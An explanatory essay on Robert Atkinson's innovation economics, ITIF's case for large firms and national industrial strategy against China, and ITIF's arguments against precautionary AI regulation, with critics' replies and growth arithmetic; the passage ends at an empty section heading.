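# Robert Atkinson's innovation economics and ITIF's positions on AI regulation

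## Who is Robert Atkinson, and what is innovation economics?

Robert D. Atkinson is an American policy analyst who founded the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank for science and technology policy, in 2006 and led it for twenty years. He is best known for what he calls innovation economics, the doctrine that innovation drives economic growth and that government should promote it even when that means departing from market outcomes. ITIF also works on artificial intelligence, where its analysts oppose precautionary regulation, which restricts a technology before anyone has proved that it does harm. Most of ITIF's recent AI papers are by other writers, chiefly Daniel Castro, so Atkinson's economics may not explain them.

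Atkinson has a doctorate in city and regional planning from the University of North Carolina. His staff biography, ITIF's *Robert D. Atkinson*, describes a career spent almost entirely in policy institutions. He was a project director at the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology until a Republican majority closed it in the mid-1990s. There he led a study of how information technology was changing American cities. He then ran the Rhode Island Economic Policy Council, a partnership of the state's politicians, companies and unions, and later became vice president of the Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist Democratic think tank. Every administration from Clinton's to Biden's gave him an advisory post. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) credited a brief by Atkinson and ITIF with helping to inspire President Obama's proposal for a National Network for Manufacturing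 Innovation.

Castro, who joined ITIF in 2007 and directed its Center for Data Innovation, became president on 4 May 2026. ITIF described the board's choice as unanimous. Atkinson stayed on as a senior fellow. He still publishes most weeks, more often on industrial rivalry with China than on AI. In November 2026 he complained that Washington talks about AI while neglecting other advanced industries.

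### Productivity, and the technologies that raise it

Productivity growth is the yearly rise in output per hour worked. Small differences compound, so output per hour doubles in about 70 years at 1 percent annual growth but in about 35 years at 2 percent. Since people cannot work ever longer hours, productivity limits how far incomes can rise. Atkinson (2019) calls it the key to higher incomes per person and a lighter public debt burden, and he wants the federal government to direct research money to the fields most likely to raise it, including robotics and AI.

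Economists usually split productivity growth into two parts, following work that Robert Solow of MIT published in 1957:

growth in output per hour = (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour) + a residual

If output per hour grows by 2 percent, capital per hour grows by 3 percent, and capital earns a third of national income, then extra capital explains one percentage point of the growth in output per hour. The other point is the residual, or total factor productivity. It includes better technology and anything else that lets people produce more with the same equipment.

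Some technologies contribute far more to the residual than others. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, raises productivity across many industries, often including ones its inventors never had in mind. The inventors cannot collect payment for most of that benefit, which gives governments a reason to support their work.

### Four doctrines

In *Economic Doctrines and Policy Differences*, Atkinson and Audretsch (2008) explain innovation economics by contrasting it with three schools they thought dominated Washington. Two are neoclassical, meaning their adherents see the economy mainly as a set of markets in which prices steer resources to their best use. The liberal branch is nicknamed "Rubinomics", after President Clinton's Treasury secretary Robert Rubin.

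| Doctrine | What drives growth | Use of a spare $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative neoclassical ("supply-side") | Accumulation of capital, through private saving | Tax cuts, particularly for high earners |
| Liberal neoclassical ("Rubinomics") | Accumulation of capital, through public and private saving | A smaller deficit or a smaller national debt |
| Neo-Keynesian | Demand, from consumers, firms and government | Health cover, unemployment insurance, low-income housing |
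| Innovation economics | Innovation and productivity | Research, new technology, infrastructure |

The table reflects a dispute about efficiency. Neoclassical economists aim for allocative efficiency, where resources go to the uses people value most at current prices. Atkinson and Audretsch care more about productive efficiency, which is getting the most output from the fewest inputs, and adaptive efficiency, which is an economy's capacity to change as new technologies arrive. They will accept some misallocation when these aims conflict.

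They take this ranking from Joseph Schumpeter, the Austrian-born economist whose *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) they call the doctrine's bible. Schumpeter saw capitalism as an evolutionary process. An economy that uses its resources perfectly at every moment may fall behind one that never does, because the slack can pay for progress. For example, a company with a temporary monopoly overcharges its customers today but can spend the profit on research. Atkinson's later defence of large firms starts from the same idea. In *Understanding and Maximizing America's Evolutionary Economy*, Atkinson (2014) took the evolutionary comparison further and made "evolution" the goal of policy. He conceded that some innovations do damage, such as the complex financial products of the years before the 2008 crash, which enriched their developers at everyone else's expense.

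A tax credit for research shows how the schools differ. Suppose a research project would cost a firm $100 million and earn it $90 million, while rivals and customers who learn from it would gain another $60 million. The firm rejects the project, even though society would gain $50 million overall. A 20 percent credit cuts the firm's cost to $80 million, so it goes ahead.

According to Atkinson and Audretsch, supply-siders would still abolish most such tax breaks and use the money to lower the rate for everyone, because favouring one activity draws investment away from where it would go in response to prices. Liberal neoclassical economists share that objection and also worry about the deficit. Neo-Keynesians doubt that policy can do much about productivity, and would rather cut taxes for people on low incomes, who spend more of what they get. Innovation economists accept that the credit distorts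 the market but want to increase it, because they expect the gain in innovation to far exceed the loss.

This is harsh on neoclassical economists. The $60 million in the example is an externality, a benefit that the price leaves out, so an economist who wants prices to be right has good reason to support subsidising the research. *Innovation* (Bryan and Williams, 2021), a survey for a standard handbook of industrial economics, begins with these market failures. Atkinson departs from the mainstream mainly when he goes beyond the tax credit and supports targeted funding for industrial consortia and for public bodies that help firms adopt new technology.

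Two versions of the argument differ on how often markets alone fall short. In the 2008 paper, Atkinson and Audretsch write that markets relying on price signals alone "will not always be as effective" as partnerships between government and business. The short version published a month later, The Globalist's *Building a 21st Century Economic Framework* (2008), says markets alone will "always be less effective". The milder wording leaves room to judge each case on the evidence. It also fits the rest of the paper better, since Atkinson and Audretsch accept neoclassical advice for stable markets and warn that politicians could use innovation economics to justify bad interventions.

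Their evidence that innovation matters more than capital comes largely from comparisons between countries. In one study they cite, Peter Klenow and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare attributed more than 90 percent of the variation in the growth of income per worker to how effectively countries use their capital, and only 9 percent to how much human and physical capital they have. Atkinson and Audretsch add that other studies find a smaller share. A year later, in *Making Washington Focus*, Atkinson (2009) wrote that in some studies as much as 90 percent of growth in income per head "comes from innovation". If he had results of this kind in mind, he inferred too much, because the part that capital doesn't explain includes not only innovation but also the effects of honest courts, competent managers, and the movement of workers and capital to the firms that use them best. The last of these is allocative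 efficiency, which ranks low in the doctrine.

### The race for global advantage

Four years after the paper with Audretsch, Atkinson and his ITIF colleague Stephen Ezell used the doctrine to describe American decline in *Innovation Economics* (2012). They argue that nations are in a race for innovation and that the United States is losing it.

Their main example is manufacturing. They write that most economists attribute the loss of factory jobs to automation, which had earlier reduced farm jobs. Tyler Cowen's review on Marginal Revolution, *Innovation Economics* (2012), reprints their figures. In the 1990s, manufacturing productivity rose 56 percent and employment fell 1 percent. In the 2000s, productivity rose 61 percent and employment fell 32 percent. These figures imply that output grew roughly 54 percent in the first decade and under 10 percent in the second. Factories shed workers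 in the 2000s because output had nearly stopped growing while automation kept reducing the labour needed per unit at about the same pace as before.

Computers and electronics accounted for 113 percent of even that small growth in manufacturing output. The rest of manufacturing lost 6 percent of its value added between 2001 and 2010, while the whole economy grew 15.8 percent. Ending the comparison in 2010 makes the argument look somewhat stronger, because the deepest recession in decades had just ended and slumps hurt factories more than most businesses. But a recession alone would not explain why motor vehicles and textiles were both down by 39 percent.

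Other countries were trying harder. ITIF's *At Innovation Economics Launch, Sobering Data and Noble Aspirations* (2012) reports that speakers at the launch discussed some three dozen countries with national innovation strategies. Atkinson lamented that America "went from making things to making money". A summary published by LSE, the London university, for a talk by Ezell describes Britain between the 1950s and the 1980s as the closest parallel to America.

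Writing for the conservative think tank American Compass during the Covid recession, Atkinson drew on the economists Richard Lipsey and Kenneth Carlaw to explain why markets do not correct this. Nobody can calculate the return on a technology that does not yet exist, so firms cannot work out the right amount to invest. Innovations also make other innovations possible, and the people who benefit do not pay the original innovator. The 2008 paper adds coordination failures, such as when nobody builds charging stations until drivers buy electric cars, and drivers won't buy the cars until there are stations.

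Countries can gain from their neighbours' inventions, but they become rivals in industries where costs fall as output grows, because a country that starts early can keep its lead. This tempts governments to support their own industries unfairly, through such means as tariffs, manipulated currencies, discriminatory technical standards and disregard for other people's patents. Atkinson and Ezell call this "innovation mercantilism". They do not object to state support in itself. A research subsidy can add to the world's stock of innovation, while a rigged standard mostly moves production from one country to another. The distinction is hard to apply in practice, because a generous subsidy to a domestic chip factory does some of both.

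Atkinson had already outlined the remedies in his 2009 essay. He wanted a corporate tax code that rewards research, new equipment and training; a National Innovation Foundation to fund industrial research and help firms adopt technology; and a national budget that separates investment from ordinary spending. He also backed two law professors' proposal for an office in the White House budget agency that would review how new federal rules affect innovation.

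*The Economist* reviewed *Innovation Economics* favourably, although its August 2010 cover story had argued that industrial policy almost always fails. ITIF's *Economist's Strange Attack on Industrial Policy* (2010) had replied that the magazine confused industrial policy with innovation policy and that private firms alone could not have created the internet. Two years later, the magazine's reviewer called the work "a valuable book", in an excerpt reprinted by the bookseller Schweitzer Online. The reviewer agreed that American leadership had eroded faster than most Americans thought, that economists often fail to see how innovation depends on whole ecosystems of organisations, and that innovation mercantilism can hurt its targets more than traditional mercantilism.

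Cowen found the book "far more mercantilist than I feel comfortable with", though its authors use that word as an accusation. He still thought it was full of information and took the manufacturing figures seriously. But he noted that much of the measured growth in computers reflects better machines, not a bigger industry. He read the rest of the figures as support for his own thesis that America has very few dynamic sectors left, a kind of stagnation that could happen without foreign cheating.

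The harshest review came from the left. Baker (2012), of the Center for Economic and Policy Research, argued that the recession needed no new explanation, because a burst housing bubble had removed $1.4 trillion of yearly demand and the government's stimulus was far too small to replace it. His case on the recession is much stronger than the book's. ITIF's *Innovation Economics* page presents weak innovation as a cause of the slump and the slow recovery, but Atkinson conceded in 2014 that neo-Keynesians give good advice after an asset bubble bursts. The crash can't explain all of the stall in factory output, since much of it came earlier, though Baker would blame that on an overvalued dollar. He also asked why a book about innovation never questions the patent system, when drug patents alone cost buyers an estimated $270 billion a year and public funding or prizes might pay for the same research.

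### Does mainstream economics neglect innovation?

Atkinson has long complained that conventional economists treat innovation as "manna from heaven", something that enters the economy from outside their models. This is true of Solow's model. It was also broadly true of the profession. Before 1960, only eleven articles in three of its leading journals had "invention" or "innovation" in their titles.

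Gordon (2022) recounts in *How to Boost the Payoff from Innovation* that a generation of growth economists, including William Nordhaus and Robert Lucas, then built models in which technical change is endogenous, meaning it arises within the economy being modelled. Lucas's student Paul Romer followed with the classic version, which began new growth theory and earned him a Nobel prize in 2018 (Minneapolis Fed, *Investing in Innovation*). In 2025, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences honoured Joel Mokyr, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt "for having explained innovation-driven economic growth" (*The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025*).

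Aghion and Howitt's theory expresses Schumpeter's ideas in equations. A firm pays for research in the hope of gaining a monopoly, which lasts until the next innovator displaces it. In a simple version, the monopoly is worth V = π / (r + λ), where π is the yearly profit, r the interest rate and λ the yearly chance of displacement. Because innovation depends on incentives in this model, policy can change it. Markets in the model can produce too much research as well as too little, because part of a newcomer's profit comes from the firm it displaces. Atkinson's account of market failure leaves out this result.

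Atkinson treats this literature as part of innovation economics. He and Audretsch list "endogenous growth theory" among the field's other names, call Romer a leader in it and quote Aghion as an innovation economist. If Romer and Aghion count as his allies, they have won the profession's top prize twice in eight years, which makes it hard to argue that the profession neglects innovation. In 2009 Atkinson argued that the efforts of Romer and a few others were "still not far along", citing the Harvard economist Elhanan Helpman, who had written that the mystery of growth remained unsolved. In 2014 he placed the newer research prompted by the financial crisis "at the edges of conventional economics". As of November 2026, ITIF still presented innovation economics on its *Economic Theory* page as the sounder alternative to neoclassical and neo-Keynesian economics.

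The answer has some merit. The prizewinning models explain innovation by assuming rational firms and market equilibrium, assumptions Atkinson rejects. Conversable Economist's *A Nobel for the Economics of Technology* (2025) called the 2025 winners fully deserving but the committee's citation overstated, because nobody has yet fully explained innovation-driven growth. The work also offers little help to a senator who wants to know how to raise productivity growth by a percentage point. Alan Blinder, an adviser to President Clinton whom Atkinson likes to quote, said economists don't know how to do that.

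So the complaint fits the advice economists give in Washington much better than it fits their research, though "neglect" may be the wrong word even for the advice. Greg Mankiw, who chaired George W. Bush's Council of Economic Advisers, opposed picking industries because he thought officials lack the foresight, and he cited the Soviet Union as proof. Atkinson thinks the comparison is silly, but Mankiw's argument is about the competence of governments, and an economist could accept it while agreeing with everything Atkinson has written about the importance of innovation.

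## Why does Atkinson favour large firms and a national industrial strategy?

Atkinson favours large firms because he thinks they deliver most productivity growth, which he believes should be the main aim of economic policy. He argued this in *Big Is Beautiful* (2018) with Michael Lind, a co-founder of the New America Foundation who has written an economic history of the United States. They disputed the American belief that small businesses supply most of the country's jobs and inventions.

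### Small firms or young firms?

Much of that belief goes back to a 1979 report by David Birch of MIT. Birch examined more than 5 million employment records from the business-information company Dun & Bradstreet and concluded that firms with fewer than 100 employees had created over 80 percent of new jobs between 1969 and 1976. *Debunking the Myth of Small Business Job Creation*, an article Atkinson and Lind adapted from the book, reports that Birch later called this a "silly number" that he could change at will by picking a different starting point or interval. When the economist Catherine Armington tried to replicate the result for 1976 to 1982, she got 56 percent, which is much closer to small firms' share of existing jobs.

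Such figures are unstable partly because firms move between the small and large categories. Suppose the cutoff is 100 workers, and a company has 95 workers one year, 105 the next and 95 the year after. A count that classifies firms by their size at the start of each year records ten jobs gained by small business and then ten lost by big business, even though the company ends up the same size as it started.

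Start-ups also inflate job-creation figures. A new firm had no workers the year before, so it can only add jobs in its first year, and if it fails, the losses count against a later year. Atkinson and Lind quote the entrepreneurship researcher Scott Shane, who found that it takes 43 start-ups to produce one company that employs anyone besides its founder ten years later, and that company has nine employees on average. In one sample of businesses started in 1998, 81 percent of founders had no desire to grow their business.

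In the book, Atkinson and Lind also compare firms by size on pay, productivity, research spending, safety and job security, and find that large firms do better on nearly every measure. They therefore want policy to be size-neutral, with laws and subsidies that treat firms of all sizes alike. Small businesses would lose their tax breaks and their exemptions from environmental and workplace rules. If a firm can't survive without special treatment, they write, "then maybe it should die".

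Ryan Decker, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, reviewed the book in detail in March 2019 and accepted much of its argument (Decker 2019, *Big is Beautiful*). He agrees that larger firms are on average more productive, that their productivity grows faster, and that small businesses don't deserve their reputation for creating jobs. He also thinks the evidence that corporate concentration hurts consumers is weaker than it once looked. In one much-cited study, the mark-up of prices over costs rose most in sectors such as education and restaurants, where concentration had risen least.

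His main objection is that Atkinson and Lind sort firms by size when they should sort them by age. John Haltiwanger and colleagues showed in 2013 that among firms of the same age, size does not predict how fast they will add jobs. Young firms create a disproportionate share of American jobs. Since most firms start small, a policy that burdens small firms is likely to burden young ones.

Neither Atkinson nor Lind seems to have answered Decker directly. The closest thing to a reply is their adapted article, published two months after his review. In it they cite what appears to be an early version of the Haltiwanger study and agree that a firm's age matters rather than its size. But they add that start-ups also destroy jobs and that the average one stays tiny, both of which Decker had already granted. His argument is about the exceptions, which Shane's figures on the typical start-up don't address.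 Nobody can tell in advance which new firm will be the next Microsoft or Google, so the many failures may be worth accepting for the few that succeed.

There are also reasons to expect some inventions to come from outsiders. An employee of a big company may have little to gain from a brilliant idea, and managers may struggle to judge its value. The first version of a new product often looks poor to the company's existing customers. Atkinson and Lind themselves tell how Apple brought Xerox's ideas to market. They are not very worried about the long decline in the number of new American firms, because they think the missing firms would never have grown. Decker replies that since 2000 the decline has included high-tech firms, and that fast-growing young firms have become rarer.

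He also doubts that the proposals are size-neutral. The book proposes subsidies to help big American corporations compete with the state-backed champions of other countries, and on the same page proposes that Washington punish countries that subsidise theirs. Even identical rules affect firms unequally. If complying with a regulation costs $200,000 a year, that is 10 percent of revenue for a firm with sales of $2 million, and 0.002 percent for one with sales of $10 billion. A uniform rule therefore favours the large firm, but exempting the small firm would favour it instead, so "true size neutrality is impossible in a world with fixed costs". This objection applies to the principle itself, because a legislator who adopts it still favours either small firms or large ones.

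Decker's last complaint is about how Atkinson and Lind treat profits. They say that rising concentration is harmless because it has not raised large firms' profit rates, but also that large firms deserve support because their higher profits pay for innovation. Both claims can be true if large firms' profits were always high and have stayed at that level. But then rising concentration hasn't brought in extra money for research, which removes one of the main reasons for welcoming more concentration.

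Stacy Mitchell, who campaigns for local business, attacked the book's statistics in Washington Monthly. Atkinson and Lind report that workers at large firms earned 54 percent more in 2015 than those at companies with fewer than 100 workers. Mitchell points out that the data describe establishments, not firms, so a branch of the Gap counts as a small business. In firm-level data, large firms still pay more on average, but the difference is much smaller, and it disappears for the lower-paid half of workers.

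Mitchell also accuses Atkinson and Lind of misstating their opponents' views. She says the book makes Barry Lynn of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, seem to want everyone to go back to being a farmer or shopkeeper. By her account, he wants public regulation of network industries, a few competing firms and strong unions where production needs scale, and decentralisation in banking, retail and farming. Mitchell is not a neutral critic, because Atkinson and Lind place her in the same "cult of small business", but her claims about Lynn are specific enough for readers to check against his writing.

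In Current Affairs' *Can Business Of Any Size Be Good?*, Christine Bader, a former Amazon employee, calls the case for large firms compelling "if productivity is your only God", but she rejects productivity as the only goal. People start small businesses to escape a boss, and she thinks economists should count that as a benefit.

### From large firms to national champions

Decker thought the book assumed a single national interest that coincides with the fortunes of large established firms. Atkinson and Lind turned that assumption into a doctrine the same year in *National Developmentalism*, an article for the quarterly American Affairs that divides American economic thinking into five schools.

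| School | Associated with | Do nations compete economically? | Role of government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global libertarianism | Friedrich von Hayek, Ludwig von Mises | No | Umpire |
| Progressive localism | Louis Brandeis, Elizabeth Warren | No | "Biased bully" that favours small firms |
| National protectionism | Donald Trump, industrial unions | Yes | Caretaker of existing industries and jobs |
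| Global neoliberalism | Presidents from Reagan to Obama | Mostly no | Umpire that retrains the losers |
| National developmentalism | Alexander Hamilton, Friedrich List | Yes | Coach |

Atkinson and Lind chose the labels, and Mitchell's complaint applies to some of them, since Senator Warren would not describe herself as a bully. They belong to the last school. A coach helps domestic firms innovate, export and become more productive, and protects them from unfair foreign competition. Atkinson and Lind want to maximise the American economy's productivity relative to other economies, even if the world as a whole might be better off with industries located elsewhere.

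Like Schumpeter, Atkinson values large firms because their profits can pay for research, whereas profits in a perfectly competitive market barely cover the cost of capital. Atkinson and Lind also cite the economist William Baumol, who thought that a few rich firms competing with new products had driven most modern innovation. They accept a dominant firm's high prices provided it puts most of the profit into the next round of research.

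That leads them to distrust antitrust law. Their best example is RCA, which dominated early colour television. The Justice Department made RCA give its patents to American competitors free of charge but let it collect royalties abroad. RCA depended on licensing income, so it licensed Japanese manufacturers, and they soon took over the American market. According to one study, RCA's dominance had added 2.26 percent to the price of a television.

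Their other main example is weaker. Under similar pressure, AT&T licensed the transistor to 35 companies in 1952 for a small fee. It also licensed foreign companies, including Sony, which later beat American electronics firms. But Atkinson and Lind acknowledge that the licences also helped Texas Instruments and the predecessor of Intel. If forced licensing helped to build the American chip industry, the example is poor evidence that antitrust ruins American technology.

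They also admit that large firms often break their side of the bargain. Under pressure from Wall Street, many prefer raising their share price to investing, and corporate laboratories like Bell Labs have largely disappeared. They gave this problem a paragraph near the end of a section in 2019, but by 2026 it had become Atkinson's chief concern.

### Industries of national power

In a January 2022 article quoted by ITIF (2022), Atkinson wrote that market forces should continue to guide most industries, but that strategic ones need "explicit sector-based strategies" that government and business carry out together. ITIF's *The Case for Legislation to Out-Compete China* explains that a research tax credit isn't such a strategy because any industry can claim it.

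ITIF's *Marshaling National Power Industries to Preserve US Strength and Thwart China* (2024), which launched a project on strategic industries, counts an industry as strategic if it directly supports the defence industrial base, or if losing it would leave the United States dependent on an adversary that could use the dependence for coercion. ITIF now calls these "national economic power industries". In *The Case for Policy Transformation to Avoid Losing the Techno-Economic-Trade War*, Atkinson (2026) writes that it is too late for America to win against China, which is too big and advancing too fast, so America must aim not to lose.

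He explained the economics to a Senate subcommittee in July 2026. Advanced industries have high fixed costs: a company spends enormous sums before it sells the first chip or aircraft. If F is the fixed cost, q the number of units sold and c the cost of making one more, then

average cost = F / q + c

If an airliner costs $20 billion to develop and $50 million to build, each one costs an average of $100 million when the maker sells 400, but $60 million when it sells 2,000. With the higher sales, the maker can cut its price or spend more on the next model. Each sale one company wins therefore also holds back its rival. Atkinson (2026) argues in *Measuring What Matters* that if Western countries limited sales of China's COMAC jets, Boeing would have the money for its next generation of aircraft and COMAC would slow down, even with its subsidies. He would mind much less if Airbus won, because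 Europe is an ally and doesn't want to wipe out the competition.

The argument holds for industries with costs like these, but it doesn't identify which firm or project a government should back. That was Mankiw's worry about industrial policy, and Atkinson partly concedes it. According to ITIF's *Publications*, a list of his recent work, he wrote in October 2026 that the federal government lacks the capacity for the industrial analysis his strategy needs. He proposes building that capacity. ITIF's *National Economic Power Conference* (2026), held in Washington on 17 November, included discussion of a proposal for a semi-public agency for advanced industry, modelled on the Export-Import Bank.

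The most hostile reply has come from China. Su (2026), in *抵抗“中国经济侵略”？* ("Resisting 'Chinese Economic Aggression'?"), calls the economic war a fiction that serves to push through domestic reforms and keep allies in line. Much of the article is polemic, but Su makes one good technical point, that ITIF's index of advanced industries measures specialisation rather than strength. The index uses a location quotient, which is a country's share of world output in those industries divided by its share of the whole world economy. Taiwan scores 2.1, South Korea 1.77, China 1.36 and the United States 0.88, though Taiwan is not the most powerful of the four. In absolute terms, China has 24.9 percent of world output in these industries, the United States 22.3 percent, and the United States and its allies together 55 percent.

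Atkinson uses figures for both market share and specialisation. He told the senators that China holds nearly a quarter of the world market, which agrees with Su, and that American output would have to grow by $1.5 trillion to match China's as a share of GDP, which measures specialisation. The second number sounds more alarming than it should. But Su's figures cover a single point in time, so they can't show whether China is catching up in most of these industries, as Atkinson claims.

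### Not a free-market doctrine

Atkinson wants plenty of state intervention, unlike libertarians, who oppose regulation and also reject subsidies as "crony capitalism". ITIF's *National Developmentalism* (2024), which restates the 2019 doctrine, blames the 2008 financial crisis on poor financial regulation and mocks the belief that deregulation is always good. It is just as hard on the left, which it accuses of dividing the pie without growing it, and argues that redistribution can wait until growth is robust.

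*Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 3* (Atkinson 2026) argues that the most important reform is to change what American firms do with their profits. In the early 1980s, the average firm had 20 institutional shareholders, who owned 13 percent of its shares. By the early 2010s, it had 152, who owned 55 percent and mostly wanted quick returns. Atkinson would use the tax system to encourage firms to keep and invest their earnings rather than pay them out to shareholders, and he would set up public funds to invest alongside them. He called the resulting system "national power capitalism". In the ninth part of the series, published in November 2026, he renamed it "national economic power capitalism" and contrasted it with market capitalism, "societal capitalism" and socialism.

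Atkinson therefore judges regulation by its effects. He opposes rules that slow productivity or weaken a strategic industry, and may welcome rules that strengthen one. ITIF devoted a session at the November conference to the obvious danger of this much state direction. According to the agenda, anti-statist instincts kept Cold War America from becoming a "garrison state" and so helped it outlast the Soviet Union.

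### What follows for AI

Applied to AI, these ideas favour large developers. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) has a very large fixed cost. A company with more customers can spread that cost further and spend more on the next model. Atkinson would see breaking up such a company as a repeat of the RCA case. He and Lind made that comparison in 2019 about calls to break up Google, Apple and Amazon, which they described as national champions.

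Other ITIF analysts now make an argument about foreign governments that closely resembles Atkinson's view of antitrust, though the resemblance doesn't prove that he is the source. In *Comments of ITIF*, a filing to the US Trade Representative, Balbontin and Nagrath (2026) list Brazil's digital markets bill as an emerging trade barrier and accuse South Korea's competition authority of bias against American companies.

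Atkinson also wants federal research funds to go to the power industries, including AI, and would double engineering's share to at least 30 percent. He supports closing the National Science Foundation's social science directorate if the savings go to fields such as engineering, biology and computing.

Companies that build AI or supply its chips would gain from much of this, and Su names Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia among ITIF's funders. That is a reason to check the arguments carefully. But the funding does not explain all of them, since few large companies would lobby for a tax on their payouts to shareholders.

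Decker's objection also applies to AI. OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded in 2021, are leading developers that were recently start-ups. A policy built around the technology giants of 2015 might have shut them out. But both relied on billions of dollars from Microsoft, Amazon or Google, so Atkinson and Lind could fairly reply that these young firms needed big ones to get this far.

Atkinson accepts that AI is important but does not think it should come first. In a commentary published on 20 November 2026, "AI, AI, AI... Yes, But America Focus on Other Advanced Industries, Too", he argues that AI crowds out attention to other industries in which America competes with China. A month earlier he had argued that the boom in chips and data centres was not a manufacturing revival, because factory output was stagnant.

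Others agree with Atkinson on this. Singhal, Kortis and Mischke (2026) write in *Why America's AI Boom Isn't an Industrial Boom* that the AI boom has yet to reshape investment across the wider industrial economy. In June the economists Simon Johnson and Elisabeth Reynolds warned in Bloomberg that the United States could "win AI" and still lose the technology race. MIT News' *How the US Could ‘Win AI’ But Lose the Tech Race* summarises their remedy as more research on critical minerals, semiconductors, biotechnology, quantum computing and drones. According to the figures Atkinson gave the Senate, China is close behind the United States in AI innovation, but level or ahead in nuclear power and in electric vehicles and batteries.

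## How does the framework become a case against precautionary AI rules?

ITIF's main objection to precautionary AI rules is that they delay a technology that could raise productivity. Castro and his colleague Michael McLaughlin made this case at length in ITIF's *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), when fewer than half of the world's businesses had built any AI tools into their work.

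Castro and McLaughlin define the precautionary principle as the view that if an innovation might harm the public or the environment, its proponents must prove that it won't, and government should limit its use until they do. They prefer the innovation principle, which holds that most innovations do good and pose modest, reversible risks, so government should let them spread and add guardrails where necessary. They argue that markets, lawsuits and existing laws can usually handle the harm, and that new rules make sense only where there is a "reasonable expectation" that these won't be enough and the harm would be more than minor.

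By that test, a regulator could act before anyone is hurt. But in the summary of the same report, Castro and McLaughlin advise governments to wait and deal with specific problems "if they occur", a much stricter test. They also accept that precaution makes sense for nuclear power, where a mistake can be catastrophic.

ITIF attacks a strong version of the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration, the best-known statement of the principle, is much weaker. Under it, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. A government could follow that and still apply ITIF's "reasonable expectation" test.

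Castro and McLaughlin list eleven policies they consider precautionary. Some are easy to argue against, such as a taxi industry group's request that New York ban self-driving cars for 50 years. But the group wanted to protect drivers' jobs, which has little to do with waiting for proof of safety. Castro and McLaughlin make a stronger case against a proposed National Algorithms Safety Board, which would license "major" algorithms. They argue that the Food and Drug Administration already checks algorithms in medical devices, that nobody has a good way to decide which algorithms are major, and that frequently updated software might need repeated approval.

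They also oppose the right, under the EU's data protection law (the GDPR), to human review of important automated decisions. In one test, 20 lawyers took an average of 92 minutes to look for risks in five non-disclosure agreements and were 85 percent accurate. An AI system took 26 seconds and was 94 percent accurate. If a lawyer had to check every result, most of the time saved would be lost.

They wanted "algorithmic accountability" instead. An organisation that uses an algorithm should be able to verify that it works as intended, and should find and correct any harm. Penalties would rise with negligence and damage. Regulators would work sector by sector and hold AI to the same standard as people, so a self-driving car would have to be safer than a human driver but not perfect.

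### From productivity to regulation

In Long (2026), in *AI Is a Productivity Engine for the US Economy*, an ITIF analyst connects this position to growth. Long argues that misguided fears about jobs and inequality lie behind calls for AI pauses, data centre moratoriums and sweeping rules, when AI could raise American productivity and so make the country more competitive. With the intermediate steps filled in, the argument goes like this:

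1. AI is a general-purpose technology. This is a question of evidence.
2. General-purpose technologies raise productivity growth for decades. Theory and economic history support this, but neither tells us how large AI's effect will be or when it will come.
3. Rules that precede proof of harm delay the technology. Theory predicts that added costs discourage investment. The size of the effect needs evidence, since a clear rule can also encourage firms that were unsure what the law allowed.
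4. Lost growth compounds. This is arithmetic, but only if the rule lowers the growth rate for good.
5. Rival countries gain. This follows from Atkinson's theory of industries with high fixed costs, provided the rule burdens American firms more than foreign ones. A safety rule for AI sold in the United States would bind Chinese sellers too.

The first step, that AI is a general-purpose technology, looks sound, although Atkinson left open in ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025) whether AI was only "a very effective narrow technology". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and two other Federal Reserve economists find that AI appears to have all three marks of a general-purpose technology: it spreads widely, leads to related inventions and keeps improving. They add that AI already seems to be speeding up research, and cite the apparent solution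 earlier in 2026 of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

### Atkinson's 22 percent

At a House Oversight roundtable on 16 April 2026, according to a summary by ITIF, Atkinson said that one extra percentage point of productivity growth a year would make American GDP 22 percent larger by 2045. That would in turn cut annual deficits by $640 billion. The first figure comes from compounding over 20 years:

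1.01^20 ≈ 1.22

This assumes that the whole extra point arrives immediately and lasts two decades. If it built up evenly over the first ten years, GDP would be about 17 percent larger. Atkinson has given good reasons to expect a slow start. In the 2025 ITIF article, he notes that Edison powered the first home with electricity in 1882, but 90 percent of American homes didn't have it until the late 1940s.

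His forecast in that article is also lower. Output per hour grew 2.3 percent a year from 1947 to 2007 and has averaged 1.6 percent since, and Atkinson expects AI to bring growth back towards the old rate. That would add at most 0.7 percentage points a year, which is still a large gain because it would make GDP about 15 percent larger after 20 years.

The cost of regulation is a separate calculation. Suppose AI does add a percentage point a year to growth, and a rule delays the start by one year. By 2045 GDP is 1.01^19 ≈ 1.21 times the baseline, about 1 percent less than it would have been without the delay, and that gap doesn't widen. If the boost from AI eventually runs out, as the boost from earlier technologies did in the long-wave theory Atkinson favours, the delayed economy catches up. If a rule instead permanently removes a tenth of AI's contribution, GDP is about 2 percent lower in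 2045, and the gap keeps growing. Castro and McLaughlin do not distinguish between delaying AI's contribution and permanently reducing it.

Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts data centre investment at about 2.5 percent of GDP, or $840 billion a year, so 1 percent of GDP is roughly $340 billion. A rule would have to delay AI across the whole economy for a year to cost that much, and a permit system for self-driving trucks would cost far less.

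Delaying regulation may also cause problems that compound. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) borrow the programmers' idea of technical debt, where each shortcut in the code makes the next change harder. They argue that Washington has done the same in technology policy by stretching laws written for other industries, and they want Congress to create a new expert agency. Castro and McLaughlin reject a single AI regulator, arguing that nobody would want one agency to regulate all human decisions. The debt analogy doesn't include a growth rate, so it can't be compared with Atkinson's 22 percent, but it does mean that a government can't assume waiting is harmless.

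### Has AI added the extra point?

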